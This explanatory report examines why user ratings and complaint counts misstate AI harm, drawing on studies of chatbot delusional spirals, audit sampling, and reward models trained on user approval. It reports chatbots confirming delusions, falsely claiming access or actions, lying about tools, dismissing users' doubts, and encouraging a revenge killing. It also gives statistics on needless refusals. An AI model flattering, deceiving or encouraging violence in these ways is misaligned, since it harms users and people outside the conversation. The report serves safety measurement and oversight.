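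Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the marking was noisy. Answers with identical advice sometimes got different marks only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". If the grades for real conversations have the same fault, some of the thumbs-up clicks in the main study went to answers that did no harm. That seems less likely for the severe cases, in which Claude confirmed a delusion, than for the moderate ones, in which a user habitually asked what to do.

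### Faults that users cannot see

Users who dislike flattery in principle may still fail to recognise it, and they can't report an answer as biased if it looks impartial to them. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on Cheng and colleagues' study, says in Stanford Report (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet participants in the study rated the sycophantic and critical replies about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). Participants often described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, those who thought the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected.

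Users miss other faults because they lack the knowledge to check an answer or cannot observe what the model did. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. One participant relied on the chatbot's erroneous explanation of physics, came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another came to believe that the chatbot was building a special new AI system for them. An ordinary user can check on such work only by asking the chatbot.

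A labelling model, Gemini 3 Flash, flagged more than 83,000 messages in which a chatbot implied, implausibly, that it had access, had taken actions or could keep commitments. These messages appeared in all 19 logs. The label was unreliable, as people confirmed only five of the 14 flagged messages they checked. But even if only about a third of the flags were correct, such claims would still be common.

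One participant noticed a problem only because the chatbot contradicted itself, sometimes claiming to have access to certain material and sometimes denying it. The participant was convinced that it had access, and wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." A developer reading this would learn that the chatbot's statements conflicted, but would need a record of what it could access to know which were false.

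### When the user shares the false belief

A delusional user may be the person least able to report a problem. Clinicians call it *loss of insight* when someone cannot recognise that their beliefs or experiences are part of an illness. Accounts from relatives are therefore especially useful.

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbot use, collected such accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them. Affected people wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Pairs of clinicians recorded what each account described.

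| Described in the report | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations for why loss of insight appeared so much more often in second-hand accounts. People in a delusional episode may be unable to recognise or report what is happening to them. Or relatives and friends may write mainly about cases that are more severe or conspicuous.

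The rest of the data fit a mixture of the two. Second-hand accounts described far more isolation and about two and a half times as many broken relationships, which suggests those cases were worse, or at least more visible to others. But hospital admissions were about equally common in both groups, so severity may not explain the whole difference. Everyone who sent in a first-hand account had come to see their chatbot use as harmful, so people who were still convinced the chatbot was right are probably missing from the data.

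The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. Affected people more often described what the chatbot had done, while relatives more often described what had happened to the person. A relative who has not read the conversation may still see that someone has stopped sleeping or talking to friends. A developer investigating a case would want both accounts and the conversation itself.

The accounts are self-selected and unverified, so they can't establish how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them. The raters also agreed only moderately on loss of insight (Cohen's kappa of 0.58). Still, the accounts show that a developer who heard only from users would form a different impression of these harms than one who also heard from families.

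The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied show how people behaved while the harm was developing. All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. Romantic messages appeared at least once in every log, and at least five times in 15 of them. One user thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for".

Moore and colleagues also tested whether conversations went on longer after particular kinds of message. For each kind, they fitted the equation

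$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the number of messages still to come, $x$ is 1 if the current message is of that kind and 0 if it isn't, $t$ is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The ratio $e^{\beta_1}$ then compares how much conversation typically follows a message of that kind with how much follows other messages at the same stage. For messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the ratio was more than 2. For messages in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient, it was more than 1.5.

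These are correlations, and people who were already attached to a chatbot may have both talked longer and used more affectionate language. The labels matched the majority view of human checkers only 78 percent of the time, and most of the conversations whose model is known were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The study reports no ratings, but a developer could count affection, thanks and long conversations as signs of approval, and all three were plentiful in conversations that the users or their families later called harmful.

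Users sometimes raised doubts. One gave the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that cast doubt on its supposed sentience. The chatbot dismissed this material and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A chatbot can in this way talk a user out of a doubt that might have become a complaint.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

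Sometimes the person who rates an answer is not the one it harms. A user who gets the convincing scam email or sexualised picture of a classmate they asked for has every reason to be pleased, and may praise the model, as some users in Liu and colleagues' logs did after improper requests.

The Claude study provides little evidence about deliberate harm because its screening removed users with malicious aims. But it contains many conversations in which users could have hurt other people without intending to. Among conversations with reality distortion potential, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Claude sometimes labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and some users based decisions to end relationships on its judgments. The advice could be right if the partner really was abusive, but Claude had heard only one side, and the partner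 could neither correct the account nor rate the answer.

Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's point of view. When a participant then decided not to apologise, part of the harm fell on that other person, who had never seen the reply and could not know that an AI had influenced the decision.

In the chat logs, Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged such thoughts, 17 percent in one passage and 33 percent in another. Neither is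 precise, since human checkers confirmed only three of ten messages that the labelling model had flagged as encouraging violence. The people being threatened were not in the conversation, so they could not have reported it.

Families are in a better position, because they can often see that something is wrong and may know that a chatbot is involved. Of the 90 second-hand accounts in Morrin and colleagues' data, 40 came from parents, children or siblings and 27 from partners. Some of these people may have been harmed themselves, since 11 of the accounts described a divorce and five the loss of child custody. They could report what they saw because the Human Line Project's form was open to non-users. A stranger who receives a scam email usually can't tell that an AI wrote it, let alone which one, so they would not know which developer to contact even if every developer had such a form.

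## Why counts of user reports misstate risk

Users seldom report harm they enjoyed, couldn't see or never heard about, but they often report ordinary disappointments. A developer who counts reports is therefore mostly counting safe answers that people disliked, and the count can fall while harm rises.

### What the total is made of

The expected number of reports, $R$, is the number of responses in each of the four groups times the chance that someone reports one, added up over the groups:

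$$R = N_{LS}\,q_{LS} + N_{DS}\,q_{DS} + N_{LH}\,q_{LH} + N_{DH}\,q_{DH}.$$

Here $N$ is a number of responses and $q$ is a chance of being reported. The letters stand for liked ($L$) or disliked ($D$) and safe ($S$) or harmful ($H$). Only the last two terms concern harm, and $R_H$ will stand for their sum. *Sensitivity* is the share of all harmful responses that users report. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of reports that concern a harmful response:

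$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{R_H}{N_{LH}+N_{DH}}, \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{R_H}{R}.$$

In a hypothetical month, an assistant gives 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful. Users like 800 of the harmful responses and dislike 10 percent of the safe ones. They report 2 percent of all responses they dislike, 0.1 percent of the harmful ones they like, and none of the safe ones they like.

The developer then makes the model more agreeable. The model again gives 1,000,000 responses the next month, but users now dislike only 5% of the safe ones. The number of harmful responses doubles to 2,000, and 1,800 of those please users.

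| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that users like | 800 | 1,800 |
| Harmful responses that users dislike | 200 | 200 |
| Safe responses that users dislike | 99,900 | 49,900 |
| Expected reports about harm | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Expected reports about safe responses | 1,998 | 998 |
| All expected reports | 2,003 | 1,004 |
| Sensitivity | 0.48% | 0.29% |
| PPV | 0.24% | 0.58% |

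Harm has doubled while the total number of reports has halved. Reading every report and counting only those about harm would hardly help reviewers detect the increase, because the expected count rises by one and chance alone moves a count of this size by about two. Reviewers might even think that reporting had improved, because a larger share of the reports would now be about harm, although users were reporting a smaller share of the harm.

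The result depends on the assumption that users rarely report harmful answers they like. If they reported those as readily as the answers they dislike, reports about harm would rise from 20 to 40, and a developer who sorted the reports would probably notice the increase. The total number of reports would still fall from 2,018 to 1,038.

Counts of user reports have failed to track harm on at least one platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compares confirmed user reports on Pinterest, an image-sharing service, with the estimated share of views that went to content that broke its rules. Across Pinterest's policies, the two correlated only weakly. One explanation the paper gives is that some users don't report content they were looking for. The paper doesn't publish the correlation,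 and people looking at pictures may report differently from people talking to an assistant, but this explanation applies to both.

### The reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators have long had to work with incomplete reports. They know how many people reported a side effect of a drug, but not how many had it. One common response is to compare the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for all the others. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, explain the calculation, which needs only four counts. Here they are for an invented AI model:

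| | Safety reports | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New model | $a = 30$ | $b = 970$ |
| Older models | $c = 100$ | $d = 9{,}900$ |

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) is

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/c}{b/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{30 \times 9{,}900}{970 \times 100} \approx 3.06.$$

The odds that a report concerns safety are about three times as high for the new model. This ratio has an advantage over a plain count because the volume of reports cancels out. If the new model had twice as many users who reported in the same way, $a$ and $b$ would both double, and the ratio would stay the same.

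By a common convention, a drug and a side effect deserve a closer look if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval is above 1. The interval here is

$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}+\tfrac{1}{c}+\tfrac{1}{d}}\right),$$

which runs from about 2.0 to 4.6, so the new model easily qualifies.

Now suppose the new model is also slow, and users send twice as many complaints about everything except safety. The ratio drops to 1.53 and the lower end of the interval to 1.02. Another 30 complaints about slowness would push the lower end below 1, and the warning would disappear with no change in harm. If the developer instead halved the other complaints by fixing the model's tone, the ratio would rise to 6.1, and the model would look more dangerous even though only its tone had improved.

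The comparison group can distort the ratio in the same way. If one notorious older model had drawn 200 extra safety reports, $c$ would be 300 and the new model's ratio would be 1.02. Drug researchers call this masking. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, and included 34 drugs as negative controls, for which an undistorted ratio should be about 1. Their median ratio was 0.16, because a few groups of drugs accounted for so many of the reports that other drugs looked protective. Removing the reports for two of those groups raised the median to 0.38, and removing a third raised it to 0.44.

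Masking on this scale may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But a developer with a handful of models has a much less varied comparison group than a national drug database, so one bad release could distort the comparison more.

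Cutroneo and colleagues call a high ratio a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and insist that it does not measure risk. It cannot show how often a side effect occurs or rank drugs by safety, although many published studies use it as if it could. They recommend it as a first screen, before someone with clinical knowledge reads the individual reports and considers whether the drug was the cause. An AI developer could likewise use the ratio to decide which reports to read first.

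The ratio can mislead even when it looks right. For the invented update, it is about 2.4, reasonably close to the true doubling of harm, but reports about harm rose by only a fifth. Most of the increase in the ratio comes from the fall in other complaints.

### Trends caused by a change in who responds

The share of rated conversations that are risky can also rise when the model hasn't changed. Suppose that 8 percent of conversations about relationships and 1 percent of those about programming carry some risk to the user, which is roughly what Sharma and colleagues found for Claude. If a tenth of rated conversations are about relationships and the rest are about programming, 1.7 percent of rated conversations are risky. If people start rating more of their relationship conversations, and these grow to three tenths of the total, the figure rises to 3.1 percent, although each kind of conversation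 is as safe as before. Partly for this reason, Sharma and colleagues did not attribute the rise in their feedback data to any particular model.

A developer can correct for differences in subject by comparing relationship conversations only with other relationship conversations, or by weighting each month's figures to a fixed mix of subjects. These methods work only for differences the developer has recorded. Logs usually include the subject of a conversation, but they rarely include whether a user has become more inclined to complain after just reading a news story about chatbots and delusions.

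Timing can also distort report counts. In drug safety, the *Weber effect* is the tendency for people to report more side effects in a drug's first years on the market. New AI models may similarly attract extra reports in their first weeks. Morrin and colleagues analysed reports of psychological harm, and in most of the 86 with a usable date, the reported start of the harm fell between April and September 2025. They note that the sycophantic GPT-4o update came that April, when ChatGPT also gained a memory that carried over between chats, but add that the pattern may just reflect growing use. The reporting form also opened in August 2025, when harm from those months would have been fresh in people's minds.

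Choosing users at random for an A/B test avoids the problem of a changing mix of users, but their approval still isn't evidence of safety, as the misleading tests of GPT-4o in 2025 showed.

### Audit samples

A more direct method is to audit a sample of answers for harm and estimate the rate of harmful answers from the results. This estimate doesn't depend on how likely users are to report each kind of answer.

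Because harm is rare, detecting a change in its rate takes a large random sample. A random sample of 10,000 responses from the invented assistant would contain about 10 harmful ones before the update and 20 after. The difference between two such counts has a standard error of about $\sqrt{10+20} \approx 5.5$, so the expected difference of 10 is only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling, the developer would need about 24,000 responses from each month. At five minutes a response, reading each month's sample would take 2,000 hours.

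Developers can do better by reading more of the responses that are likely to be harmful and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier marks 20,000 of the million responses as high risk, including 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If reviewers read 2,000 of the high-risk responses and 8,000 of the others, they should find about 80 harmful responses in the high-risk group and one or two among the rest.

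Dividing 82 by 10,000 would badly overstate the rate, so each response counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i y_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $p_i$ is the chance that the response entered the sample, and $\hat\theta$ is the estimated share of harmful responses. Each high-risk response had a 1 in 10 chance, so each one sampled stands for 10 responses. Each of the others sampled stands for about 122. The expected total is correct, with 800 harmful responses from the high-risk group and 200 from the rest. The standard error falls from about 316 harmful responses per million to about 179. If the classifier works equally well after the update, the doubling is now about 3.2 standard errors.

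Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the harmful responses that the classifier ranked as low risk. Finding two of them in the sample instead of one adds 122 to the estimate. If the developer had trained the classifier on user complaints, many harmful answers that please users would end up in this group. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary a lot from month to month. If the developer left the low-risk group out of the sample, no weighting could account for the harm in it.

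### YouTube and Pinterest

YouTube has used this method for years to measure its *violative view rate*, the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its Community Guidelines, leaving out spam. According to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, the company counts views because a video that thousands of people watch within hours can do more damage than one that stays up for a day and gets 100 views.

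Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the method. Barnett (2021) explains in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* that a classifier gives each video a score, and YouTube sorts views into four groups by score and a fifth for videos with no score yet. YouTube draws a random sample of views from each group, and trained reviewers judge the videos. Every day it adjusts how many views it samples from each group, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days.

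Barnett illustrated this with a hypothetical day in which 0.2 percent of views break the rules and reviewers check a sample of 4,000 views. The riskiest group makes up 1 percent of all views but accounts for 256 of those sampled. The safest group makes up 80 percent and still accounts for 2,098, because even a very low rate adds up across so many views. This sample would contain about 24 violating views, compared with about eight in a simple random sample of the same size.

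Even so, an estimate from a single day would be imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points around a true rate of 0.2 percent. YouTube publishes quarterly figures, which average out much of this noise. The rate was 0.18 percent in the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points, and 0.10 to 0.11 percent from July to September 2022 (Google, 2022).

Barnett considered the method sound, but had no access to the underlying data and did not assess the classifier or the reviewers' accuracy. The meaning of the rate also depends on YouTube's rules. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the rate will rise if YouTube bans a new type of content, even if people keep uploading and watching the same videos.

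Pinterest takes a sample every day and has a language model label it. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight that rises with its views and its risk score, and add a small constant so that items with very low scores can still enter the sample. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5 percent in the rate.

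The risk score only affects which items the language model labels. If the score becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but doesn't drift up or down. This matters for a developer that regularly replaces its safety classifiers, since a count of what the classifiers flag would change with every replacement.

Unlike a video or picture, an assistant's response usually has a single reader, so the developer can count responses instead of views. The developer also has to decide how to treat severity, because a plain rate counts a response containing an insult the same as one containing a lethal dose. Separate rates for different harms solve part of this problem, but the rarest harms need larger samples.

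### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published estimates of this kind for ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The paper mainly tests whether a model's faults can be forecast before its release. To check their forecasts, the researchers drew uniform random samples of real ChatGPT responses after release and had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses for two successive models, the later one released in March 2026.

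| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |

Some rates rose and others fell, which a single count of complaints could not have shown. Users are also unlikely to report two of the faults that increased most. They may enjoy emotional reliance, and they can seldom see when a model lies about tools. The grader was better placed to detect these faults because it could read the model's private reasoning for such misalignment categories.

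These figures don't establish that GPT-5.4 itself was worse. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than between successive models. OpenAI also changed the instructions that accompany a model while the model was in use. Each grade covered only one response, so it could miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

Uniform sampling also finds few cases of the rarest harms, if any. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, 700,000 responses include only about 26 cases. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. Finding no cases is weak reassurance, since a sample of $n$ responses with no harmful ones is still compatible with a true rate of about $3/n$. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions oversample risky conversations and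 correct for the oversampling, as YouTube and Pinterest do.

Counting messages instead of users can also change the figures considerably. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week and 0.01 percent of messages. For signs of suicidal thinking, the figures were 0.15 percent of users and 0.05 percent of messages, though the definition for messages was somewhat broader. These figures measure distress among users, which indicates how many conversations need a careful answer. To learn how many answers were harmful, the developer must grade them separately.

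### Errors in the labels

All of these estimates depend on a person or model identifying harm correctly, and small errors matter a lot when harm is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose a labelling model flags 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. In the invented month before the update, 0.1 percent of responses are harmful, and the model flags 1.09 percent of all responses. After the update, 0.2 percent are harmful, and the model flags 1.18 percent. Harm has doubled, but the share of responses flagged has risen by only about 8 percent, because most of the flags are mistakes.

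Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction from medical testing, the Rogan-Gladen formula:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f},$$

where $\theta_L$ is the share that the labeller flags, $r$ is the share of harmful responses it catches, and $f$ is the share of safe ones it wrongly flags. With the numbers above, the formula gives $(0.0109 - 0.01)/(0.90 - 0.01)$, or about 0.1 percent, which is correct. But if the developer has slightly misjudged the labeller and believes that $f$ is 0.9 percent, the answer is about 0.21 percent, more than twice the true rate. Pinning $f$ down to within 0.01 percentage points would take nearly four million human-checked safe responses.

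It takes less work to have people check a random sample of the flagged responses, plus some of those the labeller passed. If reviewers read 1,000 of the roughly 10,900 responses flagged in the month before the update, they could expect to find about 83 harmful ones, which implies about 900 among all the flagged responses. The remaining 100 harmful responses would be among those the labeller passed, and the estimate of their number would be much less certain. This is the same weighted sampling as before, except that the labeller's flags are used to select what people read rather than to decide which responses are harmful.

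People make mistakes too. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's answers in serious mental health conversations, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Dobi and colleagues find that in many policy areas, doubtful labels and shifts in subject matter cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. A larger sample won't reduce the variation from those two sources. The developer has to write clearer labeling rules and, to compare one month with another, either keep them fixed or relabel old samples when they change.

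### Privacy

Users who report an answer choose to show it to the developer, but an audit sample includes conversations from people who made no such choice. The sampled conversations that matter most for safety are often about health, relationships or thoughts of suicide.

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues read only summaries of clusters of conversations. Language models wrote these summaries without identifying details, which makes errors harder to find. The screening model also removed about a tenth of the conversations with at least moderate risk or warning signs, so the grading model never received them.

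Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from the conversations and used only those of people who let OpenAI train on their data. They excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps conversations out of a user's history. If people use that mode for their most sensitive questions, the sample will underestimate the related harms, and weighting can't correct for conversations that could not have been selected. Because identities were removed, a reviewer who found the beta blocker advice in such a sample also could not warn the woman who received it.

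## How user ratings distort a reward model

Users rate justified refusals badly, so a reward model trained to predict their approval gives justified refusals low scores. Random errors, such as tapping the wrong thumb icon, roughly cancel out over many examples, but users' dislike of refusals nearly always lowers the rating, so collecting more ratings only reinforces the bias.

### From a complaint to a low score

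Suppose a user asks for a phishing email that imitates a bank. The assistant refuses, as the developer's rules require, and the user clicks thumbs-down. The training data now contain the request, the refusal and the label 0. If the assistant had written a convincing email, the label would probably have been 1.

Training fits the reward model's estimates to these labels. Take a group of responses that the reward model can't tell apart, and let $s$ be the share that users liked. With the penalty that Meta used for hearts, the average over the group is

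$$-\left[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\right],$$

which is lowest when $p = s$. The score therefore ends up at the approval rate. If users like 60 percent of ordinary answers and 10 percent of refusals, ordinary answers score about 0.6 and refusals about 0.1.

The easiest pattern for a reward model to learn from user ratings is that users disapprove of refusals. It could in principle learn to score justified refusals higher than needless ones, but the labels provide little basis for this. In Pasch's data from Chatbot Arena, refusals rarely won a comparison, whether or not a moderation tool had flagged the request. Refusals are also easy to recognize because they tend to open with the same few words of apology, whatever the request was.

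Many reward models learn from pairs of responses instead. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give the usual penalty,

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $r_c$ is the score of the response that the person chose and $r_r$ the score of the one they rejected. If users choose an answer over a refusal in 90 percent of comparisons, the average penalty is lowest when the answer scores $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher. As a forecast of votes, that gap is accurate. But best-of-$N$ sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the refusal now loses every time, even though one user in ten preferred it.

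### WildReward and its 572 corrections

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, measured how much damage a small number of these labels can do. They wanted to train a reward model on ordinary conversations from WildChat, without paying anyone to compare answers. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, classify the user's next message after each of 10,000 responses. It classified 82 percent of these messages as neutral, 17 percent as negative and 1 percent as positive. The researchers read 200 of them and noticed that some of the negative ones objected to correct refusals.

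For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. If a message was unclear, the model's instructions allowed it to judge by the quality of the answer, so some labels reflect the model's opinion instead of the user's. The researchers then used a step they call feedback mining to relabel about 12,310 neutral messages as positive, because each closely resembled a clearly positive message within two turns of the same conversation. They also had gpt-oss-120b check whether each response that users had rejected or corrected was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. Based on these checks, they corrected about 572 labels on justified refusals. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples.

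The four remaining levels became labels $y$ from 1 to 4. The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each response, namely whether its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its reward is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the conversation and the response. A refusal with the label 1 pushes all three probabilities towards zero, and so pushes the reward towards 1, the lowest possible value.

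To find out what each repair contributed, Peng and colleagues retrained their smaller, 4-billion-parameter model without one or both of them. They tested the results on RM-Bench, where a reward model must score the better of two responses higher and guessing would score 50 percent. Its safety questions include 284 harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, for which the better response is a refusal and the worse one is a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The other 157 requests only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these, the better response is an answer and the worse one is a refusal from a model told to be overcautious. The figures below come from the benchmark's "normal" setting, in which the two responses always match in length and formatting.

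| Training data | Accuracy when refusing is right | Accuracy when answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both repairs | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Refusal correction only | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Feedback mining only | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Neither | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the refusal correction, the reward model's accuracy on harmful requests fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent, far worse than guessing. It scored the harmful answer higher about 70 percent of the time, so a developer who trained an assistant on those scores would reward it for complying with harmful requests.

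The same change raised accuracy on safe requests from 72.0 to 97.0 percent. A reward model that always favours answering gets every safe request right and every harmful one wrong, and the uncorrected model had moved far toward that pattern. The corrected model prefers a needless refusal on 28 percent of the safe requests, compared with 3 percent for the uncorrected model, so an assistant trained on its scores would be more likely to refuse safe requests. This should mainly affect requests that sound dangerous, because the test set contains only those. On RM-Bench's chat, mathematics and programming questions, the correction changed accuracy by a point or less.

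A reward model can gain accuracy on harmful requests by becoming better at recognising them, or merely by favouring refusals everywhere. A standard measure from signal detection theory helps to separate the two:

$$d' = z(\text{refusals preferred, harmful requests}) - z(\text{refusals preferred, safe requests}).$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, and a higher $d'$ means that the reward model distinguishes the two kinds of request better. $d'$ is about 1.4 for the data with neither repair, 1.2 with the refusal correction alone, 1.3 with feedback mining alone, and 1.9 with both. With so few test questions, the differences among the first three could be chance. So the correction by itself seems to have made the reward model favour refusals without making it better at distinguishing when a refusal is right. With feedback mining added, it did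 get better at this, though it isn't clear why, and another training run might give a different result.

Whether the correction helps overall depends on what share of alarming requests are harmful. For every 100 harmful requests, it prevents about 62 wrong preferences, and for every 100 safe but alarming ones, it causes 25. If both mistakes were equally bad, the correction would do more good than harm once more than 29 percent of alarming requests were harmful. If favouring a harmful answer were ten times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold would be 4 percent.

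The 572 labels are only about 0.3 percent of the dataset, but they had a large effect because few other labels deal with refusals. Liu and colleagues found in their study of user feedback that refusals are rare in WildChat, so the rest of the data contains little evidence that could outweigh these labels. Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the problem. Peng and colleagues read 100 of their finished examples and found little noise, but a random 100 from the uncorrected data would have had only about a one in four chance of including any of the 572.

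The correction included a search for safe responses that users had disliked, but not for harmful responses that users had liked. The labeller could mark down an unsafe answer when the user's reaction was unclear, but if a user wrote "Thanks, this solves it" after getting a working phishing email, the answer would still have received a top label. The correction also counted a refusal as justified if the request involved topics such as violence, self-harm or sexual content, which is much broader than most developers' written rules. Refusing a parent who asks how to recognise signs of self-harm could therefore count as correct, and labels like that may account for some of the added preference for needless refusals.

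The conversations are still useful as training data. In RM-Bench's hardest setting, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the right one, the larger WildReward model was 69.7 percent accurate, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models. Users evidently do penalize polished answers that are wrong. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, and ran six tests on it. It improved most on the two tests of open-ended responses. None of the six measured safety, so it is unknown how far the reward model's tendencies in scoring refusals carried over to the assistant.

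### The same fault in Chatbot Arena votes

Reward models trained on Chatbot Arena votes have the same problem. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features of a response that win or lose votes, without choosing the features in advance. They represented the meaning of each response numerically, subtracted one representation in each pair from the other, and trained a small network to describe each difference with a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated its effect on the vote, controlling for length.

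On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, voters' strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs where refusal was most pronounced, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often next to an unsafe answer that had won the vote.

They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. It answered 8.9 percent of the safety questions correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Next they swapped the winner and loser in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. After 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy rose to 46.2 percent, and accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The single safety score doesn't separate harmful answers from needless refusals, so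 the swaps may have had an unmeasured drawback like the one in WildReward.

Voters also tended to vote against responses that avoided sexual descriptions. This remained true after Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain the votes. *EvalTree* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena pairs in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged one response as toxic and not the other. Voters preferred the toxic response in 51 percent of these pairs, preferred the other in 28 percent, and called a tie in 21 percent. A reward model trained on such votes learns to give low scores to refusals and high scores to some harmful answers that please users.

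The pattern reverses in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from recruited annotators, where a response that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. Those annotators were judging answers for someone else's purposes, while Chatbot Arena's visitors were asking for what they wanted. Developers often mix both kinds of dataset, and Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

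### Why correcting for silence doesn't help

Statistical corrections for silent users, such as the one that Wang and colleagues propose, leave the low scores for refusals in place. Their method treats each silent response as a mixture of possibilities. If $p$ is the chance that the user liked it and $t$ the chance that a user would act on liking it, then

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

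Suppose users like an ordinary answer 60 percent of the time, but only a tenth of those who like an answer copy it. The chance that a silent user liked the answer is then about 57 percent. Counting silence as dislike would therefore be a serious mistake, which the method avoids. For a refusal that users like 10 percent of the time, the chance is about 9 percent. This estimate is also accurate, and the refusal still gets a low score.

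The same method can make a model safer if the labels are about safety. Wang and colleagues tested it with harm-severity labels, some of which they hid to imitate silent users. An assistant trained with their corrected reward model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test, while one trained with a reward model that counted missing labels as bad scored 0.84.

### Adding approval to other scores

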